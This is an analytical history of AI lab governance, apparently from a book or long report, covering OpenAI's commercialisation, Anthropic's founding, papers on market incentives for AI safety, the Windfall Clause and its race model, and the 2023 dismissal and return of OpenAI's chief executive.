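Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees. Her February 2020 report, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), opened with an annual vote in which employees guessed when AGI would arrive. Half the lab bet on it arriving within the next 15 years. Irpan had suggested that employees held such views partly because OpenAI attracted people who thought AGI might be near, and their decisions then attracted more people who agreed with them.

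Hao's main finding was that OpenAI's private conduct didn't match its public values. She thought fierce competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had eroded its founding ideals of openness and collaboration. Many of her interviewees wanted anonymity because they feared retaliation or lacked permission to speak. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) described the Charter as having acquired a "quasi-religious quality" at the company.

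Employees were among the few people who could hold OpenAI to the Charter, so their devotion to it might have been useful. But people who are afraid to speak to a journalist may also hesitate to challenge a manager. Hao's evidence reveals less about the effect of profit, because a charity short of money is also under pressure to raise more, and OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before investors could buy a stake in it.

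Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AGI discussed their work, disagreed about Hao's report. In the thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general)*, one agreed with the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati that it read like a hit piece without an actual hit. Another accused Hao of stabbing OpenAI in the back. A third thought her criticisms were fair. This writer argued that people expect a company called OpenAI to be open, and that OpenAI exaggerated its claims, for example by announcing that its platform with Microsoft "will scale to AGI" without adding that this was only a hope. Someone else replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the whole field.

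OpenAI's defenders on the forum were not entirely independent of OpenAI, since Open Philanthropy had funded it and also paid for much of the work that the forum's members cared about. But their doubts about Hao's evidence were reasonable, because readers couldn't check what her anonymous sources had told her.

### GPT-3 becomes a product

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply without the customer having a copy of the model. OpenAI started with a limited trial and began charging that autumn. Fifteen months before it launched the API, OpenAI was focusing on technologies instead of commercial products.

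OpenAI gave several reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. The income would help pay for research, few people had the computers to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. The last was a real safety advantage, because nobody can take back a model once others have copied it. But keeping the model private also made it possible to sell, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done it for safety or for money.

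In September 2020, Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could work with the underlying model and build it into its own products. Safety doesn't explain why the contract shut out every other company, however careful, though it might explain why OpenAI gave the model to one company it trusted and not to everybody. Exclusivity was worth money to Microsoft because it kept the model from competitors.

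Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was in a weaker position than most to object, because he had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla in 2018.

### Who left, and why

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. He founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela; Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's capped-profit company in 2019.

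According to OpenAI's announcement at the time, those leaving had told the company that their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei said that his group had believed strongly in making models larger and also in the need for separate work to make them safe. In 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left because of the Microsoft deal and had not objected to selling products as such. He said that they had disagreed about how to do it, and that he thought people with their own vision should pursue it instead of arguing with someone else's.

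Hao gives a more dramatic explanation in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book on OpenAI. She writes that the founders of Anthropic fundamentally disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the danger of AI devastating civilisation. By her account, Amodei thought Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal and told people what they wanted to hear. Amodei considered this immoral and thought it could endanger humanity.

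Amodei's notes support Hao's account of his distrust. They don't contradict what he told Fridman, because someone can accept Microsoft's money and still be furious about one of the conditions, or about how a colleague handled it. But both sides had reasons to shape the story. OpenAI had an interest in making the parting look friendly, while Anthropic, as Hao pointed out, benefited from being known as the lab that put safety first.

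The departures are weak evidence that safety researchers rejected profit. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation and raised money from investors, so they evidently thought a for-profit company could be trusted with AGI if the right people ran it. They also added another team to the race, as OpenAI's founders had done five years earlier.

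## Whether markets would reward safety, 2019 to 2020

In July 2019, the month Microsoft invested in OpenAI, three OpenAI researchers published the period's most developed argument that commercial incentives could help make AI safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that AI companies had the same kinds of reasons as other companies to make safe products, but that these reasons were weaker and the companies could strengthen them by cooperating. This conclusion was convenient for a lab that had just taken on investors, but much of the paper is about how the incentives fail, and it calls for more outside oversight of AI companies, which would include OpenAI.

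Askell and colleagues considered an AI system responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and the evidence about them good enough. Responsible development requires a company to pay for tests and be willing to delay or abandon a product. The company may also have to accept worse performance, for example by limiting the speed of a self-driving car. Delay costs a company most when being first to market is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it often isn't, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, but they chose to study the more pessimistic case. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they thought this was false and warned that treating companies this way could make it true.

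### Customers, courts and rules

Customers reward safety when they can recognise it. Suppose one company's software for reading X-rays misses one tumour in 100 and a competitor's misses one in 20. A hospital that knows these figures will pay more for the first. Courts also make careless companies pay damages, and regulators can fine them. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were why drug companies, which also gain from selling early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

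These incentives are weaker for AI. A hospital can't judge a neural network by inspecting it, and the company that built it may not know when it will fail. An overconfident company will skip tests that it would have paid for if it had known the risk. Customers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but they would learn this only after people had been harmed.

Many of the people harmed by AI aren't its customers. When a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, any bias in it harms the defendants, who didn't choose the product. They might be able to sue, but other harms are too spread out for lawsuits. If thousands of AI systems together make people trust online information less, nobody can show how much of the damage any one company did.

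Regulation could cover such harms, but few rules in 2019 dealt specifically with AI. Officials who didn't understand the technology could easily make rules too strict or too lax, and companies could move to countries with looser ones. Software can also do damage faster than officials can respond, as when automated trading caused sudden market crashes. Even so, some companies wanted rules. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, where safeguards might cost a company more than they brought in. A law would at least impose the same cost on competitors.

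### Two firms deciding whether to hurry

Askell and colleagues then asked how competition would affect the remaining incentives. They described a collective action problem between two companies, using letters for the payoffs. In the example here, two firms are building similar systems, and each can either test carefully or hurry. The table gives each firm's profit in invented figures, with firm A's first.

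| | B is careful | B hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | $6 billion, $6 billion | $1 billion, $8 billion |
| A hurries | $8 billion, $1 billion | $3 billion, $3 billion |

The firms are in the same position as the trawler owners. Each earns $2 billion more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry, and each earns $3 billion instead of the $6 billion it would earn if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because A would still earn more by hurrying if it were certain that B would be careful.

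Now suppose that a hurried product looks bad beside a careful one, so a firm that hurries alone earns only $5 billion, and the other payoffs stay the same. If A expects B to be careful, it prefers to be careful too ($6 billion against $5 billion). If it expects B to hurry, it still prefers to hurry ($3 billion against $1 billion). A will therefore be careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful, whereas in the original table its trust in B made no difference to its choice.

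Askell and colleagues described five factors that could encourage competing firms to be careful. Three are trust, larger gains when both firms are careful, and larger losses when both hurry. A fourth is "low advantage", meaning that a firm gains little by exploiting a careful competitor. The fifth is "low exposure", meaning that a careful firm loses little if its competitor hurries. If firm A earned $2.5 billion instead of $1 billion when it was careful and firm B hurried, A would need only a one-in-three chance of B being careful to have reason to be careful itself. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of GoodAI had made a similar point after a workshop in Tokyo in October 2017, writing that it needed to be acceptable to come second in the race.

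A regulator could fine each firm that hurried $3 billion. A firm that hurried alone would then earn $5 billion, and if both firms hurried, neither would earn anything. Each would prefer to be careful whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust the other. The regulator would still need to be able to tell a careful firm from a hurried one.

All of this assumes that the firms lose by racing. If most of the harm fell on the public, two firms that hurried might earn $7 billion each, more than the $6 billion each would earn by being careful. They would then have no collective action problem, and no commercial reason to cooperate on safety, however much they trusted each other. Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer risks closer to the level that was best for society. They cited the companies' safety teams, published principles and occasional calls for regulation,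 but a company can have all of these and still choose to hurry.

Askell and colleagues suggested four strategies. The first was to correct mistaken beliefs about AI, such as the belief that competitors' interests conflict more than they do. Second, companies could work together on safety research. Third, they could let outsiders see more of their work. Fourth, governments, customers and the industry could reward high standards, perhaps by giving careful developers early access to the newest chips. Askell and colleagues favoured opening up in small steps, so that no company had to risk much before the others reciprocated. They also thought that companies that dealt with one another repeatedly would cooperate more easily, because each could retaliate if another broke an agreement. But they admitted that a company might not be able to tell whether a competitor was keeping its word.

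Askell and colleagues' examples from other industries suggest that voluntary cooperation needs some support. American chemical companies have a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Researchers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. Askell and colleagues thought this might be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

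Cooperation can also be illegal. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but their customers benefit, so antitrust law forbids them from agreeing to end it. An agreement to delay an AI product could look much the same to a regulator. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action, even if unfounded, could deter labs from testing one another's systems or agreeing to pause. He wanted the US government to clarify what was allowed, as Anthropic had asked it to in 2024.

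### Promises that outsiders can check

Brundage, who had co-written the 2019 paper, also helped to lead a much larger project on how a company could show that it was keeping its promises. By 2020 many companies had published ethical principles, but these weren't binding, and outsiders had little way of telling whether a company followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compared this with air travel, where people trust a manufacturer because laws and institutions keep its aircraft safe, not because its advertisements say that it cares about safety.

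"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) called for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", statements that could be false and that people can test against evidence. "We take safety seriously" barely qualifies. A better example would be "An independent team spent 500 hours trying to extract private data from this model and succeeded twice", because someone could check it with the team.

One way to test such claims is a third-party audit, in which people outside the company examine its systems or records. Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to work out how to conduct these audits and who should pay for them. Who pays matters because an auditor that hopes a lab will hire it again has a reason to be lenient. A levy on all labs would avoid this if the labs didn't choose their own auditors.

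They also recommended bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. For example, a lab might offer $20,000 to anyone who gets its model to explain how to make a poison. Bounties give outsiders a reason to look for problems that the lab's staff have missed. They also make carelessness more expensive, since a lab that tests its model badly will have to pay more often. But outsiders can find flaws only in systems they can use, so a public bounty doesn't help find flaws in a model that the lab keeps to itself.

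Brundage and colleagues also recommended that developers share more information about accidents and other unexpected behaviour. The profit motive can discourage this. Suppose five labs each have one accident a year. Publishing the details costs a lab $1 million in lost business and saves each of the other four $500,000. Each lab loses money by publishing its own accident, but if all five publish, each saves $2 million and loses $1 million. That may be one reason Brundage and colleagues wanted labs to share incidents through joint channels as well as individually.

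Haydn Belfield, another of the lead authors, said in an announcement by CSER that almost all AI developers wanted to act responsibly but hadn't known what they could do in practice. If he was right, a list of methods could change their behaviour a good deal, but developers could ignore it if they lacked a strong enough reason to be careful, as the 2019 paper had suggested they did. Brundage and colleagues accepted that some important claims are impossible to verify, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

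They also concentrated on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. OpenAI's promise to put its mission ahead of its investors was a different kind of claim, which an auditor could not verify by checking only how a model behaved.

### Certificates and lawsuits

Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, had already proposed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that a new government agency do some of this checking by certifying AI systems. If a certified system harmed someone, its makers and operators would have only limited liability. Those responsible for an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. The legislature would set general principles, the agency's experts would turn them into detailed standards, and courts would decide who was responsible after an accident.

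Suppose, again with invented figures, that an accident would cost its victims $400 million and has a 5% chance of happening, and that certification limits the company's share to $50 million. Certification cuts the company's expected liability from $20 million to $2.5 million, so the company saves money if meeting the standard costs less than $17.5 million. It could sell an uncertified system, but it would then bear the full risk. A certificate would also help customers who couldn't judge the system for themselves. But victims of a certified system may get less money, so they would bear much of the cost if the agency certified something dangerous by mistake.

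Scherer thought AI would be difficult to regulate before it caused harm, because researchers need little visible equipment, may work in many places, and can combine parts that others designed separately. Hughes had made a similar objection to looking for AI "facilities" in 2007. Scherer was more hopeful, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the work. The concentration that worried Goertzel therefore had one advantage, since regulators can find Google more easily than they can find a few programmers in different countries.

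### What profit-seeking does deliver

Seven years after Askell and colleagues wrote, Tsoy (2026) worked out in detail when companies would pay for safety without being forced to. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build it into their products. OpenAI began selling GPT-3 in roughly this way in 2020.

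Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots use the same model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may be fined or its reputation may suffer. The model's provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much to sell and how much safety training to add.

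Training reduces the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. In a simple case of the model, in which doubling the safety data halves that cost, the amount of data an agency wants behind its chatbot is

√(b × A / λ),

where b is the cost of accidents per sale without extra training, A is how much the agency's profit suffers when its costs rise, and λ is the price of a unit of data. If fines made accidents four times as costly, the agency would want twice as much data.

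Competition can make the agencies pay for more safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from the others and gain from them, although the agencies as a group gain nothing when a customer switches. With five agencies and services halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity, the formulas give about 53% more safety data than would maximise combined profit. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, because in this market safety lowers costs and there is no prize for finishing first.

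However, more competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also leaves each agency with fewer sales and so less to gain from preventing accidents. In the same example, going from two agencies to five reduces the amount of safety data each one wants by about 17%.

The provider has a weaker incentive than the agencies because its training benefits all of them, but its fees recover only part of that benefit. If it charges a flat subscription, has half of the bargaining power, and gets strongly diminishing returns from its data, it may collect only about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies can make up the difference by doing their own training, but this costs the industry more. An AGI lab that sells access to its models is in the provider's position, so the companies with the most control over the technology may have less reason than their customers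 to make it safe.

In Tsoy's model, making the provider share the agencies' existing liability wouldn't help, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. New penalties could help if further training would prevent most of the harm. A minimum safety standard never makes the product less safe in the model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak regulation could backfire, so these results depend heavily on the assumptions.

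Several of Tsoy's assumptions make the market look safer than an AGI race would be. In the model, no company can gain a large enough advantage to drive its competitors out. Tsoy also assumed that safety improves steadily with more data and that the extra training doesn't make the product less useful. The model covers only smaller failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Even for those smaller failures, the main measure of welfare counts profits and customers' gains from the products but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. A higher level of safety than the industry wants may therefore still be too low for the people who get hurt.

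### When nobody can punish the firm afterwards

Tsoy's travel agencies have incentives that mostly disappear when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has built a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only the $50 billion it has, so its expected loss is $500 million. A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would prevent expected harm worth 50 times its price, yet the company would lose $1.5 billion on average by paying for it. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because a court can't collect money that the company doesn't have. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could pay.

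Askell and colleagues thought that markets and liability might do little for safety if AI improved in one sudden leap. A company whose cyberattack system was more than a decade ahead of everyone else's could use it to undermine its competitors or seize resources, and would hardly need to please customers. In that case, they wrote, industry self-regulation or international oversight before the system was finished might work better than penalties afterwards. Scherer had likewise warned that the law might be ineffective after the fact if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk.

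Markets might still help indirectly. If customers demand audits of ordinary chatbots, auditors could gain experience before anyone builds a more dangerous system. Small accidents might also make labs more careful if they came before a large one, as Dafoe had noted. But Yudkowsky had feared that a system might behave well only while it is weak, and customers would have no reason to complain about such a system. An audit before release might find the fault, but the lab would have to let the auditors in and wait for the results while its competitors kept working.

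## The Windfall Clause, 2020

Audits and liability might make an AGI lab more careful, but they don't determine who gets the money if its AGI works. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that a company could follow his common good principle and still profit by keeping everything it earned up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and promising the rest to humanity. He called this promise a "windfall clause".

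For several years nobody worked out the details. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe said that people at the Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but worried that directors who signed such a promise would breach their duty to shareholders. He studied this legal question as an intern there in the summer of 2018 and decided it wasn't particularly hard.

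In January 2020, O'Keefe, Cihon, Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe published the full proposal, *The Windfall Clause*. It suggested that AI firms sign a contract to give away a rising share of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. OpenAI helped to pay for the work, although GovAI thanked no lab for funding in its annual reports. The six wrote that they were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause.

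### How much a firm would give

The amount a firm owes under the clause depends on its yearly profit, before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a share because a fixed sum could become insignificant if AI made the economy grow very fast. A profit of $1 trillion is 1% of a $100 trillion world economy, but only 0.1% of one that has grown tenfold.

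Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax. In the report's main example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Slice of the $5 trillion | Amount the firm gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
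| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The firm gives $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Under a clause with Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling, it would give $4 trillion. OpenAI's profit cap is closer to Bostrom's version, since everything above the cap goes to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues let the firm keep at least half of every extra dollar so that it would have a reason to keep earning. They called the schedule an illustration, and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he would be very surprised if it was the right one.

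The 1% band brings in little money, and its main purpose is practice. A firm that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to claim in court that it never meant to be bound by the contract. The people who distribute the money would also have time to set up procedures before the sums became enormous.

In 2018 the most profitable technology company, Apple, earned about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have needed two-thirds more profit to reach the first threshold of 0.1%. By the report's estimate, only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above that threshold, and no firm in history had reached 1%. Technology profits have since grown a good deal, and the largest companies may well have passed 0.1%, but they would still owe very little. If gross world product were $110 trillion, a company that earned $150 billion would owe 1% of the $40 billion above the threshold, or $400 million.

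Profit may be the wrong thing to measure. A lab that takes in $3 trillion and spends $2.95 trillion on research, staff and electricity has a profit of $50 billion and owes nothing, though it might be the most powerful company in the world. O'Keefe came to prefer a trigger based on the firm's stock market value, because managers have less reason to lower it. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

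### Why directors could sign

American courts generally let directors give a company's money to charity if they are informed, have no personal stake in the gift and believe that it will benefit the company. Delaware's courts also expect a gift to be reasonable and take some guidance from the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, which was 10% of taxable income. In practice they have been lenient. One court approved a settlement that included a company's gift to an art museum, even though some of the parties valued the gift at 15% to 17% of the company's annual income. According to O'Keefe, the museum bore the name of one of the directors and more or less housed his collection.

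Under the illustrative schedule, a firm that earned 5% of gross world product would have to give about 16% of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should disregard the size of that payment and judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compared the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

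*The Windfall Clause* estimates the expected cost for a firm that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Because money due decades from now is worth much less than money today, the estimate reduces the payments by 10% for each year of waiting. Their present value is $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in cash, also in 2010 dollars.

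The $649 million estimate is probably too low even on these assumptions. O'Keefe and colleagues multiplied by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the usual method at a 10% rate, gives about $1.08 billion. A very large company could still defend a promise of that size. The assumed 1% chance affects the result far more, and nobody knows what it should be.

The company also has to get something in return. O'Keefe and colleagues expected signing to win goodwill from customers and help with recruitment, since AI researchers were scarce and many cared what their employers did. They cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also thought a signatory would face less risk of punitive taxes or nationalisation. They pointed to a precedent in Union Minière, a Belgian company that made huge profits from uranium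 in the Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

These benefits depend on people believing the promise, but the legal argument for signing gives them reason to doubt it. O'Keefe and colleagues described the clause as a "convincing, costly signal" of a firm's good intentions, yet directors can legally sign it only because its expected cost is low. If signing costs almost nothing, a cynical company will sign for the publicity, and its signature won't distinguish it from a sincere one. By the report's own reasoning, a firm's willingness to sign is some evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon, because the lab most confident of building AGI has the most to lose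 by signing.

### When the promise becomes expensive

Suppose the same firm later has a 50% chance of the windfall, now five years away instead of 41. By the report's method, the expected cost of the clause would rise from $649 million to about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. No director would sign the contract at that cost, and directors who inherited it would try to get out of it.

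Shareholders would have trouble challenging the clause in court. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a Delaware court would normally give them three years from the signing to do so, so a shareholder who objected in the year of the windfall would almost certainly be too late. Courts also dislike cancelling the rights of an innocent third party, in this case the body entitled to the money. Many American courts enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity has given nothing in exchange. California and New York require that someone has acted in reliance on the promise, but setting up the body that would receive the money would probably be enough.

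It would be harder to hold the firm itself to the contract. A company that earned several trillion dollars a year with the world's best AI could hire the best lawyers, threaten to move, or bribe and intimidate officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested making the firm pay its opponents' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the firm in court. But they accepted that no contract could guarantee that the rule of law would survive. Facebook's options posed no such problem, because honouring them didn't threaten the company and Zuckerberg could be relied on to claim them.

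O'Keefe and colleagues also considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world a vote and a dividend. Companies would feel its effects from the first day and get used to them. The researchers granted that a firm approaching a windfall might resist the clause more strongly than such a fund. However, it is much harder to persuade companies to accept a fund that costs them something immediately. Any voluntary scheme has this difficulty, because deferring payment makes companies more willing to sign but also makes the payment more of a shock when it falls due.

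### Ways around the clause

A firm might move its profits to a subsidiary, perhaps in another country. O'Keefe and colleagues thought the contract could prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earned them. They pointed out that American companies had put off paying tax by keeping their earnings abroad, and that a contract needn't allow this. Paying the profits out as dividends first would be illegal, since a company must allow for its debts before it pays its shareholders.

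"The Windfall Clause" also argues that a firm would gain nothing by selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed the clause, because the sale price would count as profit. This is right if the buyer is a stranger who pays the full price. But if the same people own both companies, they would gain from a sale at a tenth of the AI's value, unless a court ruled it fraudulent. The clause also binds only the company, and much of the knowledge it would need to earn a windfall is in its employees' heads. Its researchers could leave and start another company, as Anthropic's founders did at the end of 2020.

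Foreign law is another uncertainty. China's company law requires firms to bear social responsibilities, which seems promising, but none of the six authors was an expert on it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where O'Keefe thought rules like Delaware's probably applied.

Another problem is that investors may prefer a company that hasn't promised to give its profits away. If so, the clause would make it harder for public-spirited firms to raise money and easier for their rivals to win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that firms could pay in shares, and that new investors could have a claim on the windfall ahead of the recipients. In *FHI Report*, a discussion of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former equity analyst explained why this was unlikely to work. Paying in shares changes little, because a company can turn shares into cash and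 back. If new shares were exempt, a startup could sign, issue shares for years and buy back the old ones, until the clause covered about 1% of the company or less. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to create special shares on the day of signing, when they would be worth very little, and hold them in trust.

The same analyst also objected that the clause would discourage useful investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% tax and a 50% donation, which is too little to attract investors. O'Keefe conceded that some innovation would be lost but thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss. The example uses the top donation rate, which applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the 20% donation rate, the same project would return 11%.

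### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three ways to distribute a windfall. A fund run by experts could pay for whatever did the most good, or a group of teams could use AI to work on poverty, disease and other problems the United Nations had set goals for solving. The third was a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe suggested splitting it into smaller trusts of perhaps 100,000 people each, or about 80,000 trusts for eight billion people.

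If the firm in the main example paid its $488 billion into such a trust, each of those eight billion people would receive about $61 a year. That could help a very poor person a lot, but it wouldn't replace a wage. The clause could support people who lost their jobs to AI only if it concentrated the money on them, or if profits were much larger than in the example.

The people managing the windfall would need oversight. State attorneys general have little incentive to sue a charity's managers, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving an outside party a contractual right to do so. No outside party had a comparable right to sue the managers of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2019.

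A tax would raise the same money with more democratic authority and stronger enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues supported taxation too, and a private contract can't stop a government from taxing anyone. They argued that the clause requires persuading only a handful of firms, while a tax requires a political majority. Tax revenue would also go mostly to the rich countries where the firms are based. An earlier conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested excusing a firm from its donations if its donations and taxes together became unreasonably heavy.

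But the clause could also weaken the case for a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues told firms that signing might make governments less likely to tax or expropriate them. A company that earned 1% of gross world product would give away 0.9% of its profit under the clause. If that donation helped it avoid a new 10% tax, the public would lose more than ten times what it gained, although people in poor countries might still be better off.

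The clause also leaves the firm in charge of its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged this and left the question of control for later. Of the four worries about profit, the clause directly addresses only one, that developers would keep the gains. It does little about developers' power over governments or about a lab that drifts from its mission. Nor did they present it mainly as a way to prevent accidents.

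### Would it make the race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the Oxford race model and argued that it could make teams less likely to cut their precautions. If every team has promised to give away part of the prize, winning has less of an advantage over a rival's safe success, so teams have less reason to take risks to win. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, funded the work.

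The new model has two extra quantities. One is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, p (τ in the paper). The other, d, is how much a firm minds the money going to good causes instead of to itself. At d = 0 it is equally happy either way, and at d = 1 a donation is as bad as a disaster. The clause has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity from e to

e × (1 − p) / (1 − p × d).

In an example with two teams, the gap between them is 0.2, their enmity is 0.5, and d is 0.2, which means they value a donated dollar at 80 cents. The formulas give these results, where a payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

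| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Second team's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does more than twice as well by promising away 65.2% of its prize as by promising nothing, because it no longer has to risk a disaster to stay ahead. Joining is attractive under a wide range of assumptions. In this example, for any d up to about 0.71, some clause would remove all the risk and still benefit both teams.

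Bova and colleagues also found that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In a race with five teams, an enmity of 1 and skill mattering no more than recklessness, the chance of disaster without a clause was 83%. Before they knew who was ahead, those teams would gain by pledging the whole prize unless they thought a donation was at least 97% as bad as a disaster. Only a pledge of the whole prize would guarantee safety, because the gap between the top two teams might be tiny. Once the leader knew how far ahead it was, it would want a smaller pledge (see the last two rows of the table), but it would usually still prefer the original clause to none.

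The pledges in this model are much larger than those in the 2020 proposal. Under the proposal, the firm with a $5 trillion profit gives away just under 10%, and the model's table shows that a 10% pledge lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to 56%. A clause strong enough to ease the competitive pressure would have to take most of the winner's profit, and directors would find it much harder to justify as a cheap promise.

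Bova and colleagues also assumed that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody can benefit from a safer race without giving anything up. A single lab or government could therefore block it by refusing. The prize must also be something the winner can give away. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, and a share of DeepMind's profits would have done little to ease that fear.

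The most serious gap is that the winner gains by breaking its pledge after the race. Bova and colleagues called the clause highly credible because firms would have no reason to abandon it while they were still competing. But once a firm has won and its AI has proved safe, the clause can no longer protect it from disaster. In the example with the 65.2% pledge, the winner has 0.87 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. Bova and colleagues acknowledged that the winner might also be able to disrupt the courts. Rivals who foresee this might not trust the promise enough to slow down.

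O'Keefe and colleagues thought their project was urgent because signing the clause becomes more expensive for a firm as its chance of a windfall rises. In 2020 they named no company that had agreed to sign, and Bova and colleagues still treated the clause as a proposal in August 2021. It isn't clear that any firm had signed one by 2026.

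## How the arguments fared once the money came, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first announced funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of DeepMind, led the round. Five years later the company raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Once labs had raised this much money, people could compare the earlier predictions with what labs did. The comparison is rough, because there are only a few labs and nobody can know what they would have done without the investors. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies, from people who left them, and from a lawsuit.

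### Firing the chief executive

Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Altman. The four directors who removed him were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within three days, Microsoft had offered Altman a research team of his own, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned within a week, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

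The board had the legal power to fire Altman but couldn't prevent his return. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the board's control had always depended on the support of employees and other stakeholders. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace, and suggests that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and could hire OpenAI's staff.

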